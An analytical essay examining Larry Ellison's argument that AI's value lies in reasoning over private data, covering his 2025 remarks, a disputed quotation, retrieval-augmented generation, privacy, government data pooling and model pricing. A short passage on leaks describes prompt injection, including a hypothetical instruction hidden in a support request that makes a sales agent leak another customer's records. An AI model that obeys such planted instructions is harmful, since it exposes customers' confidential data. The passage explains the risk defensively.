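# Larry Ellison's argument that AI's real value lies in reasoning over private data

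## What Ellison said in 2025 and what was attributed to him

Larry Ellison is the co-founder, chairman and chief technology officer of Oracle, an American software company. He was 81 at the end of 2025, when Bloomberg Law's *Larry Ellison, Not Elon Musk, Was 2025’s Defining Tech Titan* (2025) described him as playing a part in nearly every big business story of the year, including the boom in artificial intelligence. Oracle was founded in 1977 and became known for its databases, the software organisations use to store and look up their records. It has more than 400,000 customers, including Verizon, Siemens and Britain's National Health Service, according to interactive investor's *ii view*. Its newer business, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), rents out computing power and runs data centres for AI companies such as OpenAI and xAI. All its cloud services together brought in 52% of Oracle's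 revenue in the quarter it reported in June 2026.

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers on large amounts of data until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a task. A developer pays for training before it has anything to sell, whereas inference costs money each time somebody uses the model. Ellison now tends to call inference "reasoning", arguing that recent models calculate, deduce and plan.

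Private data are records that a company or government holds but does not publish, such as customer accounts, ledgers and patient files. Ellison argued during 2025 that AI is most valuable when models reason over such records, and that Oracle stands to gain because its databases hold so many of them. He had made a related appeal to governments in February, urging the United States to pool its national data for AI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’* (2025).

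### Five claims that usually travel together

Summaries of Ellison's argument tend to combine five claims into one. He made four of them, at different times and in different words. It is doubtful that he made the other, which is about commodities.

1. Inference will become a larger business than training.
2. Reasoning on private data will become a larger business than training on public data.
3. Models trained on the same public data become commodities, meaning products so alike that buyers choose on price, which pushes profits down.
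4. Most of the world's high-value private data is in Oracle databases.
5. Oracle is therefore best placed to win.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Inference could far exceed training even if company records accounted for only a small part of it, because reasoning on private data is one of its many uses. Models could become commodities without Oracle earning any more money. They could also stay very unequal in quality, and the best of them would still need access to a bank's accounts to answer a question about that bank. The conclusion that Oracle will win the market because it holds the data also assumes that customers will find it easier or safer to bring a model to their Oracle database than to let a competitor's product read the same records.

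### From June to December 2025

The claim about where the data is stored came first. In Oracle's *ORCL Q4 2025 Earnings Call* on 11 June 2025, Ellison said that "most of the world's most valuable data is stored in an Oracle database". He was partly answering competitors who said they could do AI well because they had all the data. CRN's *Oracle Q4 Earnings* interpreted this as a dig at the sales software company Salesforce, though he did not name it. He argued that AI models learn from the public internet, where companies like JPMorgan Chase do not put their internal records, but that these companies want to use the models on those records. He predicted that Oracle's share of the database market would rise as the use of AI rose.

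He also roughly estimated what that could be worth. If $10 billion of Oracle's yearly revenue from supporting customers' databases moved to the cloud, he said, it would become at least $50 billion, because cloud customers also pay for the computers and networking. The estimate covered existing customers moving to the cloud, with AI as one of the reasons they might move. He did not compare the sizes of the training and inference markets in June.

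"In an Oracle database" here means in software that Oracle supplies. Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, said on the same call that most of the database business was still "on-premise", meaning on machines at the customers' own sites. The records belong to the customers, and in most cases Oracle does not host them.

Ellison made his forecast about inference on 9 September, in Oracle's *ORCL Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (Oracle's financial year starts in June, hence the label). He called training a gigantic market and said the market for inference would be "much, much larger". He argued that developers must eventually earn back what they spend on training by selling products, and that everything they sell is inference. This is a fair description of what has to happen for the spending to pay off, but it doesn't establish that it will happen. He also described a customer who had telephoned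 to ask for all of Oracle's unused capacity, anywhere in the world. He had told analysts about a similar order in June without saying what the capacity was for; in September he said it was for inference.

That day he listed robotic factories, cars and greenhouses, simulations of molecules for drug design, the reading of medical images, bets in financial markets, and the automation of legal, financial and sales work. Some of these, most obviously legal and sales work, would draw on a company's confidential records, but a robotic car would draw on them little or not at all. Ellison explained a month later that Tesla's cars and robots need onboard computers because they cannot wait for an answer to cross a network. So a good part of the market he described in September would never use an Oracle database, and some of it would not need a data centre at the moment of use.

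He turned to Oracle's own position only after the list. He said the company was in "a pretty good position to be a winner" in inference because it was "by far the world's largest custodian of high-value private enterprise data". This is a weaker claim than the one he made in June, since the largest custodian of something may hold well under half of it. The closest he came to measuring this was to compare Oracle with companies that sell business applications. He said they count their customers in tens of thousands, while Oracle counts "millions of databases", but the number of databases is little evidence of the value of the data in them.

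Ellison made both the broad argument and the narrow one in his keynote on 14 October at AI World, Oracle's annual conference in Las Vegas. In the transcript, published as *Oracle at AI World 2025* (2025), he called training AI models the largest and fastest-growing business in human history, bigger than the railways. He then said that the "much, much larger opportunity" lay in using the models. His examples there were early cancer diagnosis and robot surgeons, and towards the end of the speech he moved on to drones that spot forest fires and wheat that absorbs more carbon dioxide.

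Separately, Ellison said that models had learned from everything on the internet but that "to reach their peak value" they also needed access to privately owned data, and that most of the high-value private data was already in Oracle databases. He first spoke loosely of training models on this data, then explained that they only look up the records when they need them. Oracle had given a model access to its own customer records and asked which customers were likely to buy another Oracle product in the next six months, and which product. It then had software write to each of them with the three most suitable customer references, so that a Swiss bank would hear about other Swiss banks. In a second example, from health care, a model would combine a patient's test results with the latest medical literature and the insurer's rules, and propose the best treatment that the insurer would pay for.

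Both examples depend on confidential records, unlike a robot surgeon's eyesight. But Ellison gave no market size for them. In October, his comparison with training was still about the use of AI in general.

Within days, press reports misstated some of Ellison's remarks. The headline of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Training AI Models Is a Bigger Prize Than Building Them* contrasts training with building, though they are the same activity. Ellison had said that using models was the bigger prize. The Next Platform's *Ellison* reported that he said most of the world's private data was in Oracle databases, leaving out his qualifier "high-value". Without it, the claim is much broader, because it includes all email archives and video folders.

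Ellison narrowed his argument on 10 December, in Oracle's *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call*. He repeated that training models on public data was the largest and fastest-growing business in history, and then said that letting models reason on private data would be "an even larger and more valuable business". In September he had compared training with inference, but now he compared training on public data with reasoning on private data. He also dropped the robots and greenhouses, and his main example was now a salesperson who asks which customer to approach next. The information needed to answer that is scattered across contracts, the sales system, the support system and public sources.

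Ellison's December forecast claims more than his September one, because it requires reasoning on private data alone to outgrow training, not just inference as a whole. Nothing he said in September about cars or drug design supports this stronger claim, and he gave no new argument for it on the December call. He also didn't give a date or dollar figure for either forecast in any of these appearances, which makes both hard to prove wrong.

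Ellison went back to the stronger wording and said that Oracle databases "contain most of the world's high-value private data". He also stressed that Oracle's new AI Data Platform, which connects AI models to a customer's records, could reach data in other companies' databases and in any cloud. This gives Oracle more to sell, but if software can reach records wherever they are, holding them in Oracle databases gives the company less of an advantage over competitors.

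### The "commoditized" quotation

Ellison may never have said the best-known sentence in this argument. In January 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *All LLMs Are Trained on the Same Data* quoted him on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. According to the quotation, the models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and xAI had all learned from the same public data, so they were "all basically the same", and "that's why they're becoming commoditized so quickly". The magazine said the quotation came from the December earnings call.

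The words attributed to Ellison are not in the transcript of that call, in either his prepared remarks or the questions and answers, and no form of the word "commodity" appears there. They are also missing from StatementDog's *甲骨文 (ORCL) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, which prints the English text of the same call with a Chinese translation. The two transcripts seem to be independent because they contain different errors. The first has AI models "reasoning across all your databases" where StatementDog has them "resonating", and it misspells executives' names that StatementDog gets right. One transcriber might drop a sentence, but it is much less likely that two dropped the same one.

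Smaller details support the same conclusion. The quotation names Anthropic, but nobody mentions the company in either transcript; the models Ellison listed that day were from OpenAI, xAI, Google and Meta. The magazine also quotes him as saying that "the future lies in leveraging private enterprise data", but that sentence is in neither transcript.

Other outlets carried the quotation, but they add little evidence that Ellison said it. TelecomLive's *Oracle cofounder Larry Ellison on the biggest problem that all AI models* consists of two short paragraphs that share whole phrases with the magazine's article, including one about "razor-thin differentiation", and end with a link to a longer piece elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *Larry Ellison Says AI Race Will be Led by Those with Access*, from 27 January, words the quotation differently and runs two of its sentences into one. It also reports that Ellison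 "acknowledged" growing competition from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, an observation the magazine had made itself. The three outlets appear to be repeating one story rather than reporting independently.

The claim attributed to Ellison was circulating as a paraphrase by 20 December 2025, ten days after the call and weeks before it appeared in quotation marks. Blockchain.News' *Larry Ellison Says AI Models Are a Commodity* (2025) summarised a post on X by Edward Dowd, a financial commentator, who was relaying a user identified only as "Daniel". In this version, Ellison had described models trained on public internet data as becoming a commodity with no lasting protection against competitors. The article contains no direct quotation and does not mention an occasion.

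Half of what was attributed to Ellison has a source. In the October keynote he said that ChatGPT, Llama and the rest had all learned from all of the data on the internet. He also told customers, there and on the calls, that they could pick whichever model they liked, as if the models were interchangeable. The conclusion that the models are therefore much the same and losing their value does not appear in the transcripts of the keynote or the June and September calls. Parts of the keynote suggest that the models differ. Ellison singled out Anthropic for writing computer code, described Google DeepMind's work on the shapes of proteins as highly specialised, and explained why a model that drives a car must differ from one that works on a legal problem.

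The word "commoditized" appears once in these transcripts, in reference to Oracle. In September, Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler asked how Oracle would keep its business of renting out data centres for training from being commoditized. Ellison replied that Oracle's networks moved data faster, and that doubling the speed halves the cost for a customer who pays by the hour.

Ellison may have said the disputed sentence somewhere else. The keynote transcript ends just before he takes audience questions, and Oracle held a meeting for financial analysts at the same conference. But the press names the wrong occasion, and until a recording turns up, the sentence is best read as a paraphrase that someone later put in quotation marks.

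The confusion continued into 2026. The Mainstream's *Sridhar Vembu backs Larry Ellison’s view* reported Ellison's remarks on private data as coming from "a recent event", but the words it quotes match the October 2025 keynote almost exactly, including the phrase "peak value". The article is therefore poor evidence that he renewed the argument in 2026. Its statement that "AI is rapidly commoditising" comes from Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, not Ellison.

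## Ellison's case: AI models that use private data without being trained on it

An AI model can answer questions about a bank's own accounts only if it has access to them. On Oracle's September 2025 call, Ellison said that large banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs cannot share all of their data with OpenAI, xAI or Meta, and that "they won't do it". The banks still want to use AI models, so a supplier that lets them do so without giving their data to the developers has something to sell. Better models won't remove this need, because a model cannot learn from public text what one company owed another this morning.

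This version of the argument requires the system to give correct answers and keep the records private. It doesn't depend on how much of the world's valuable data Oracle holds. One of Ellison's examples in September was a company asking how the latest tariffs would affect next quarter's revenue and profit. Answering that requires both the public tariff rates and the company's private data on its orders, suppliers and prices.

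### Training or looking things up

In his October keynote, Ellison first said that models must be trained on private data, then said that they "do not get trained on your private data", according to the transcript in *Oracle at AI World 2025*. He named the technique he meant as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant records when somebody asks a question and gives them to the model with the question. But he later spoke of having to "train the model on all of the insurance rules", moments after describing the same step as RAG.

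Ellison proposes that models retrieve private data rather than train on it. Slides that Oracle (2025) published after the speech present retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as a way to add information the model did not have during training, such as the latest news, current share prices and privately owned data. In May 2026, *Sovereignty, Security, and Compliance for AI* by Sözen Esen (2026), a security and privacy director at Oracle, quoted Ellison's statement that models do not get trained on private data.

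Retrieval also fits the promise of privacy, because it leaves the model unchanged. If a model were trained on private records, traces of them could appear in its answers to anyone who uses it, including employees with no right to see them. Nobody has a dependable way to remove a single customer's file from a model after training, and the model would be out of date as soon as new orders came in. Oracle also sells fine-tuning, which trains a separate copy of a model on a customer's data, but Ellison's demonstration did not rely on it. According to Oracle's *Data Handling in Generative AI*, the customer manages the fine-tuned model.

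### How retrieval works

Suppose a manager asks which customers have complained about late deliveries. By then, a small AI model called an embedding model has turned each passage in the company's records into a list of numbers, or vector. The model's developers trained it to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. The database stores each vector with a pointer to the original passage, which can stay where it is.

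When the manager's question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the database looks for the stored vectors closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. |a| and |b| are their lengths. The answer is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

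Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. In this example, the question is (3, 4), a note reading "the parts arrived two weeks after the promised date" is (4, 3), and an invoice for office chairs is (4, −3). All three vectors have a length of 5. The note scores (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96, while the invoice scores (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0. The search therefore finds the note, although it shares no important word with the question. A note praising a punctual delivery might score nearly as well, because it is about the same subject, so the model still has to work out what each passage means.

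The database should withhold any record that the manager has no right to see. Software then gives the model the question and the remaining passages, usually a few or a few dozen, and the model writes its answer from them.

Ellison said in September that vectors are the form in which large language models understand information. This obscures how ordinary RAG works, where the system uses stored vectors to find records and then gives the model the text of those records. The private data therefore has to go, in readable form, to wherever the model runs.

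### What the sales demonstration needed

Ellison said vectorising and RAG made Oracle's sales demonstration possible. In it, a model predicted which customers would buy again, picked the product and had references emailed to those customers. Finding similar passages is only part of what these tasks require.

A similarity search on the question of who will buy would return similar passages, such as a salesperson's note that a customer hopes to upgrade in the spring. Twenty such passages would be useful leads but would leave out nearly all of Oracle's customers. Covering every customer requires a database query to collect each one's past purchases, contract dates and support requests, and then a forecast. The usual way to forecast is to fit a statistical model to earlier cases in which the company already knows who bought. This is still training on private data, though the model is small and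 the company can keep it to itself.

Similarity search is more useful for choosing the product. If each vector represents a customer instead of a passage, the database can find the companies most like a given one, and a query can then count what those companies bought next.

Choosing the references mostly requires exact matching. A query can match a Swiss bank with other Swiss banks using only the country, industry and products owned. These are ordinary database fields, so the query will not return an Austrian insurer merely because it is similar. Similarity search could then pick out the banks whose comments best fit the buyer's concerns. Sending the emails requires an agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a series of steps. Ellison said that a model could generate this agent from a one-line instruction, but that Oracle had given the model more detailed instructions.

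He called the result amazing, but did not say how many of the predicted customers went on to buy, or whether the list was better than one the sales staff would have drawn up. The demonstration is evidence that the system can produce a list of prospects, but not that the list is useful.

Oracle also sells database tools to supplement RAG. Oracle's *OCI Enterprise AI Features* lists RAG separately from a tool that turns plain English into SQL, the language for querying databases. When Oracle adopted OpenAI's GPT-5, it promoted vector search together with tools that let the model work with the database directly. The tariff question would need both vector search and database tools, because forecasting the profit requires first totaling the affected orders.

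Stevens (2026), in *Oracle Database pitches one engine to tame enterprise AI data*, points out that generic models can write SQL but don't know how a company defines revenue (his outlet's video studio was a paid media partner of the Oracle event he covered). A query that counts cancelled orders as sales, for example, will return a precise but wrong total.

Retrieval suits Ellison's health care example better, since medical papers and insurers' rules are mostly text and change often. He imagined a doctor in Britain who wants to prescribe Ozempic just after a rule change that limits payment to patients above a certain body mass index. A retrieval system can use the new rule as soon as it is in the database. But if the search misses it, the doctor may get a confident answer based on the old rule.

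### Who sees the records

Ellison told analysts that customers would get their answers "without ever compromising the safety and security of your private data". A company that never trains a model on a customer's data may still store that data, and must process it to produce an answer even if it stores nothing. A bank therefore needs to know who runs the computer that the model is on.

Who processes a request, and where, depends on the model, according to Oracle's *Generative AI Dedicated Cluster Shapes by Region*. Oracle runs models from Cohere and Meta on its own machines, along with OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. xAI's Grok runs in an Oracle data centre, but xAI manages it. Google runs Gemini itself, so questions sent to Gemini through Oracle go to Google. Requests from Oracle's American regions stay in the Americas and those from Frankfurt stay in the European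 Union, but Google may process a Gemini 2.5 Pro request from Osaka anywhere in the world.

Yet in its guide to data handling, Oracle answers a flat "No" to the question of whether it shares prompts with outside providers such as xAI or Google. The two statements are compatible only if "share" means letting the provider keep the text or use it for its own purposes, which is probably what Oracle intends. Oracle's *Generative AI Service FAQ* says that Grok processes data with "zero data retention", meaning that the text is not kept once the model has answered. This protects the bank, but it also makes the bank dependent on xAI's conduct as well as Oracle's.

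Oracle is more cautious in its contract than Ellison was in his September remarks. Under the AI terms that took effect two weeks after he spoke (Oracle, 2025), outside models may process a customer's content on other companies' infrastructure, and those companies' own terms may apply. Oracle commits to protecting the content in its cloud services as its main agreement with the customer requires. But it supplies outside AI and all AI output "as is", disclaims liability for both, and makes the customer responsible for checking that output.

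A bank that wants only Oracle to handle its records can choose a model that Oracle runs, but it then gives up Gemini and Grok. Sözen Esen lists only Cohere and Meta's Llama for the separate clouds that Oracle offers to European and British customers with strict rules about where data may go. Ellison promised customers both the model of their choice and complete privacy, but in practice they may have to give up some of one to get the other. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that customers would soon be able to pay for its leading models with Oracle credits, but did not say where the models run.

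### How records can leak

The answers can also leak records. In tests, security researchers have gotten retrieval systems to output the passages they had just retrieved. They have also used prompt injection, hiding instructions in a document that the system will later retrieve. A model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may follow a command in the data. Other researchers have reconstructed much of the original text from stored vectors, so the vectors need as much protection as the records. Success rates vary widely between systems, and these results don't prove that Oracle's product leaks.

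Oracle's sales agent would be an attractive target because it reads many customers' records and emails outsiders. An attacker could, for example, plant an instruction in a support request telling the agent to include another customer's details in its next message.

Criminals also steal data by simpler methods. Shortly before the October keynote, Oracle had to patch a flaw that a ransomware gang was already exploiting, according to a link beside Computer Weekly's *AI will create a better world, says Oracle’s Ellison*. The flaw was in E-Business Suite, a set of Oracle applications for finance and other office work, and the gang used it to copy data from many organisations and demand payment. The flaw didn't involve AI, but the gang reached the data through an application that had legitimate access to it, as an AI agent would.

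Oracle replies that it limits what the model can access. Sözen Esen describes encryption, access based on each user's role, scans of requests and responses, and AI features that stay off until the customer turns them on. By November 2026 Oracle was also promoting Deep Data Security, which puts the access rules in the database. Stevens reported that every request an agent makes then includes the user's identity.

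This addresses part of the problem well, since nobody can trick a model into revealing a record that the database never released to it. It helps less when the user or agent legitimately needs broad access, as the sales agent does. In those cases, Oracle has to rely on its scans, and no known filter catches every hidden instruction.

### Government data

Ellison meant the argument to cover governments too. In September he spoke of customers using AI to run "businesses and governments", and said that Oracle now dealt with heads of state because AI was so important to them. He had already explained what he wanted from governments in February 2025, when Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, interviewed him by video link at the World Governments Summit in Dubai.

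Quiroz-Gutierrez reported Ellison as saying that a country's data might be spread over 3,000 databases. Ellison wanted governments to put all of it in one place where a model could use it, "and then ask whatever question you like". According to the organisers' account, World Governments Summit's *Oracle CTO* (2025), this would include health records, test results and genomic data to improve the population's health, and data on farms, utilities and climate to help agriculture. He also promised savings and less fraud. He said the data centres would have to be inside each country for privacy, and compared them to airports and ports. Ellison was proposing a database for a model to consult, although eWeek's *Ellison Thinks US Should Let Oracle AI Study All National Data* described the plan as uploading the data into an AI model.

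Ellison said in Dubai that governments had to move everything onto a single platform. This is in some tension with his pitch to companies in October, when he said Oracle's new products could reach records wherever they were. Governments can have good reasons to combine records, such as matching a patient's hospital file with a test result held elsewhere, but they can do that for one purpose at a time without pooling everything they know about their citizens.

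Pooling data makes a theft more damaging. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into the US Treasury only two months earlier. Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) cites a breach at the federal personnel office that was disclosed in 2015 and affected more than 22 million people. It is about a central database that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) reportedly wanted to build, but most of its objections also apply to Ellison's proposal.

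One of them is legal. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally stops American agencies from disclosing a person's records without consent, with twelve exceptions, including disclosures to officials who need the record for their duties and disclosures for uses compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected it. A database meant to answer any question anyone asks is hard to fit within these rules. But Brookings warns that the law may not prevent such a database, because agencies could arguably comply by publishing notices of broad new uses.

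Ellison cited DOGE's supposed discoveries of misspent money as a reason to use AI against fraud. But one DOGE project, which added checks to benefit claims made by telephone, flagged only two out of 110,000 claims as very probably fraudulent and slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%, according to documents that Brookings cites. The project tested only one type of claim in one way, so it is weak evidence of what combined records could reveal, but Ellison offered no figures of his own.

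Access controls don't address the fear of surveillance, because in this case the government is the authorised user. Ellison's own views have not reassured critics. In September 2024 he predicted constant monitoring of both police and public, and said that "citizens will be on their best behavior" (Hetzner, 2024, *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state*).

He also has a commercial interest in the advice. In Dubai he singled out Britain's National Health Service (NHS) for its "incredible amount of population data", which he called too fragmented. Two weeks later Blair's institute published a report that also called the country's data infrastructure fragmented. Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin report in *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair* that Ellison's foundation has given or pledged at least £257 million to the institute since 2021. Oracle has earned £1.1 billion from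 the British public sector since the start of 2022. The institute later recommended linking data from the NHS, the tax authority and the welfare department, all of them Oracle customers. It denies promoting Oracle's interests and says that governments alone choose their suppliers.

Some of the institute's former staff worried that governments would become trapped with a single supplier. Geoghegan and colleagues found a case in Rwanda, where the government advertised in 2021 for a new database system because it was paying too much for Oracle's licences and support.

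## Are AI models becoming interchangeable, and where would the money then go?

Ellison may never have said that models are "becoming commoditized", but others have. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, told a London conference in May 2025 that models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini had become commodities, and that their developers' only lasting advantage was access to capital (Nolan, *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital*, 2025). In February 2026, he counted about half a dozen organisations with roughly equal models that overtook each other every few weeks (*How will OpenAI compete?*). In July he wrote in *Ways to think about token pricing* that these organisations were using mostly the same science and training data and getting mostly the same results. He expects models to end up as low-margin infrastructure unless something changes, though he says nobody can know yet.

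Sridhar Vembu and Mark Hura hold similar views, and both have a commercial interest in them. Vembu's company, Zoho, sells business software and would benefit from cheap models. Hura is Oracle's president of global field operations. He told a conference in Paris in July 2026 that a company's advantage lies in its private data and not in the model it buys, as Dina reported in *Oracle's Mark Hura* (2026). Hura's claim is more modest than Evans's, because he could be right even if models stay very unequal. However good a model is, it gives a company no edge over competitors who can also buy it.

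### Cheaper old abilities, expensive new ones

Developers mostly charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions was falling by a factor of 40 each year. For fixed levels of performance across six tests, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900, but the steepest falls were recent and Epoch was unsure they would last.

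Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and Epoch AI used the same range in 2026. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites Epoch for a factor of about 13. Even at the lowest rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost $20 in a year and $4 in two. Epoch warned that the measured fall may be partly an artefact, because developers train many small models to imitate larger ones, and these models tend to do better on tests than their general reliability warrants.

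The newest models have not followed this trend. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, compared prices from 2020 to 2026 and found that the cheapest class of model halved in price about every 1.1 years and the middle class about every 1.55 years. Prices for each developer's best models showed almost no trend, and time accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Du attributes this to models that reason at length before they answer, which cost 31.5 times as much on average as those that don't. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, calculated in May that Google's prices were tripling each year as new models replaced old ones.

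That began to change in the summer. OpenAI launched a small model called Luna in June 2026 at $1 per million tokens of input, and cut the price to $0.20 five weeks later. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points out that without the cut, Luna would have been worse value on OpenAI's own chart than a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models can limit what other developers charge without winning many customers, and Luna's price cut fits that argument well.

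In September the price war reached larger models. Nolan reported in *What AI slowdown?* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagships within hours of each other. Two weeks later, Tunguz suggested in *A Change in AI Strategy* (2026) that models had just become commodities. He reported that prices had fallen by 41% while token use rose by 50%, and that the leading models' share of tokens had fallen from 53% in August to the mid-40s. If the price and usage figures cover the same purchases, total spending fell by about a tenth.

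But token share does not measure revenue share. At July's list prices, Anthropic earned as much from one million input tokens on its Opus 5 model as OpenAI did from 25 million on Luna. Prices at the top of the market also stayed high. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on Anthropic's share prospectus, lists Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens, 50 times the price of Luna, which customers would not pay if they thought the two models were interchangeable.

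Falling prices also do not always lead to low profits. Amazon's cloud business has cut its prices 134 times since 2006, yet its operating margin reached a record 39.5% in early 2025. Dubach (2026), in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, gives these figures but doubts that model developers can do the same, because a customer can switch models by editing two lines of code.

### How different the leading models are

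Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability. In its May 2026 table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored between 156 and 157. The margins of error overlap. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so a three-point gap amounts to less than three months of progress. This supports Evans, at least on average. But models with similar overall scores can still differ greatly on the particular work a law firm or software team needs done.

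Open-weight models were further behind, by an average of four months or eight index points. Four months may understate the lag, since eight points is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Later measurements collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for working out from photographs how to assemble furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

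The largest open-weight model of the summer was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 tests Moonshot chose and ran, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. The difference would still be noticeable to a company that needs the best available model, but probably not to one that wants to sort invoices.

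Buyers do switch between AI developers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises press reports that the payroll software company Rippling moved coding work from Anthropic to OpenAI, and that OpenAI has also offered discounts to the coding company Replit and an American bank. Sacra describes companies that use both developers and shift work between them as each new release changes which is better at a given task. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, is more doubtful that customers move so easily. It judges that a benchmark lead fades within 6 to 12 months but that switching costs persist.

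AI models are commodities only if buyers can switch easily and see no difference worth paying for. Much of this switching suggests that buyers do see such differences. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this largely to customers disliking several of its models and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Price matters too. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra.

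Even in the slower quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew 47%, to $16.96 billion. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's was $13.07 billion for all of 2025, according to the accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, Sacra valued the company at $1.5 trillion. That price makes little sense unless investors expect Anthropic to avoid the fate Evans predicts.

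Large revenues don't refute Ellison, since companies selling a commodity can also have enormous sales. Profits are a better test but harder to interpret. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Excluding share-based pay and charitable donations, it had a profit margin of 15%, down from 19%. Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to the cost of renting extra computers at short notice, which is a sign that demand exceeded its computing capacity.

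### Does the same data produce the same model?

According to the sentence attributed to Ellison, AI models are becoming commodities because they share the same public data. That reason is weaker than the conclusion, because models built with access to the same data can still differ. Meta could learn from the public internet like everyone else, yet Evans wrote in February 2026 that it had fallen behind the leaders. By July he was citing its return as evidence that money and effort can close a gap. OpenAI presumably could use the same data for both Sol and Luna, but it launched Sol at five times Luna's price.

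Public text is also only the start of training. A model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of writing, which can include licensed books and news archives. People then compare its answers, and the developer trains it to give more answers like the ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks that software can check, such as writing a program that must pass tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers choose their own tasks and raters and mostly keep them secret.

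According to *Oracle at AI World 2025*, Ellison said in his October keynote that developers train models on public data "plus synthetic data", meaning data that software generates. He also treated Tesla's driving model as a different kind of model from Grok.

Evans has a better explanation for why the leading models stay close. Their developers don't know what happens inside a company's SAP or Salesforce system, and they lack the millions of spreadsheets that investment banks keep. They can sometimes buy this data or pay people to make it, but so can their rivals. If Evans is right, competition and money would keep the models close even if no two developers trained on the same data.

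### Training, inference and private data

Ellison's forecast that inference will outgrow training could refer to spending by AI companies or by their customers, and for now the two measures lead to different conclusions. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) puts the cost of serving customers at about $2.4 billion. If both figures are right and measure the same thing, inference for customers took a little over a quarter of the total, and most of the rest went on training and research. The figures may not be fully comparable, because Kahn also puts the cost of computing for research at $9.7 billion, which is more than the total and probably includes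 other expenses.

OpenAI's proportions in 2025 look similar. Dubach puts its inference costs at $8.4 billion, four times the previous year's, and Cape Fear Advisors puts its total costs at $34 billion, though that total includes non-computing costs.

Measured by revenue, inference is already ahead of training at Anthropic. The company's revenue in the same six months was $16.3 billion, nearly all of it from running models, which fits Ellison's point that everything the developers sell is inference. That revenue was also well above Anthropic's entire computing bill, so Evans's claim in July that training cost far more than revenue was evidently untrue of Anthropic. Oracle rents out computers, however, so how developers divide their spending between training and inference matters more to it than where their revenue comes from.

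The boundary between research and inference is also unclear. Reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt an enormous number of tasks, and each attempt means running the model. Accountants may class this work as research, but it uses a data centre much as inference does.

Demand for inference is rising, and Epoch estimated in June 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. This supports Ellison's September forecast but gives little support to his narrower December forecast about private data. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and someone who asks it for a recipe uses inference without using any company's records. Evans attributed the shortage of computing in early 2026 to "really just one use case, software development".

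It is hard to say whether coding counts as reasoning over private data. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code reads a company's unpublished programs, which are private data in the ordinary sense, but they are files in a code repository, not rows in a database of customers and invoices. If coding counts, reasoning over private data may already be a very large business, though little of it needs Oracle's database. Otherwise, there isn't much public evidence that the business is large.

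Most of that evidence comes from sellers. Hura said that Oracle's health care software drafts a summary of the patient's history before a visit, that AI had cut some construction and engineering processes by 72%, and that one customer saved more than $130,000 a year. That saving is tiny compared with what AI companies spend. Sacra repeats a report that the accounting firm PwC shortened an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them connect it to internal records. Anthropic also has a multiyear, $200 million agreement with Snowflake, a data storage company that competes with Oracle. The agreement's full value is just over 1% of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter.

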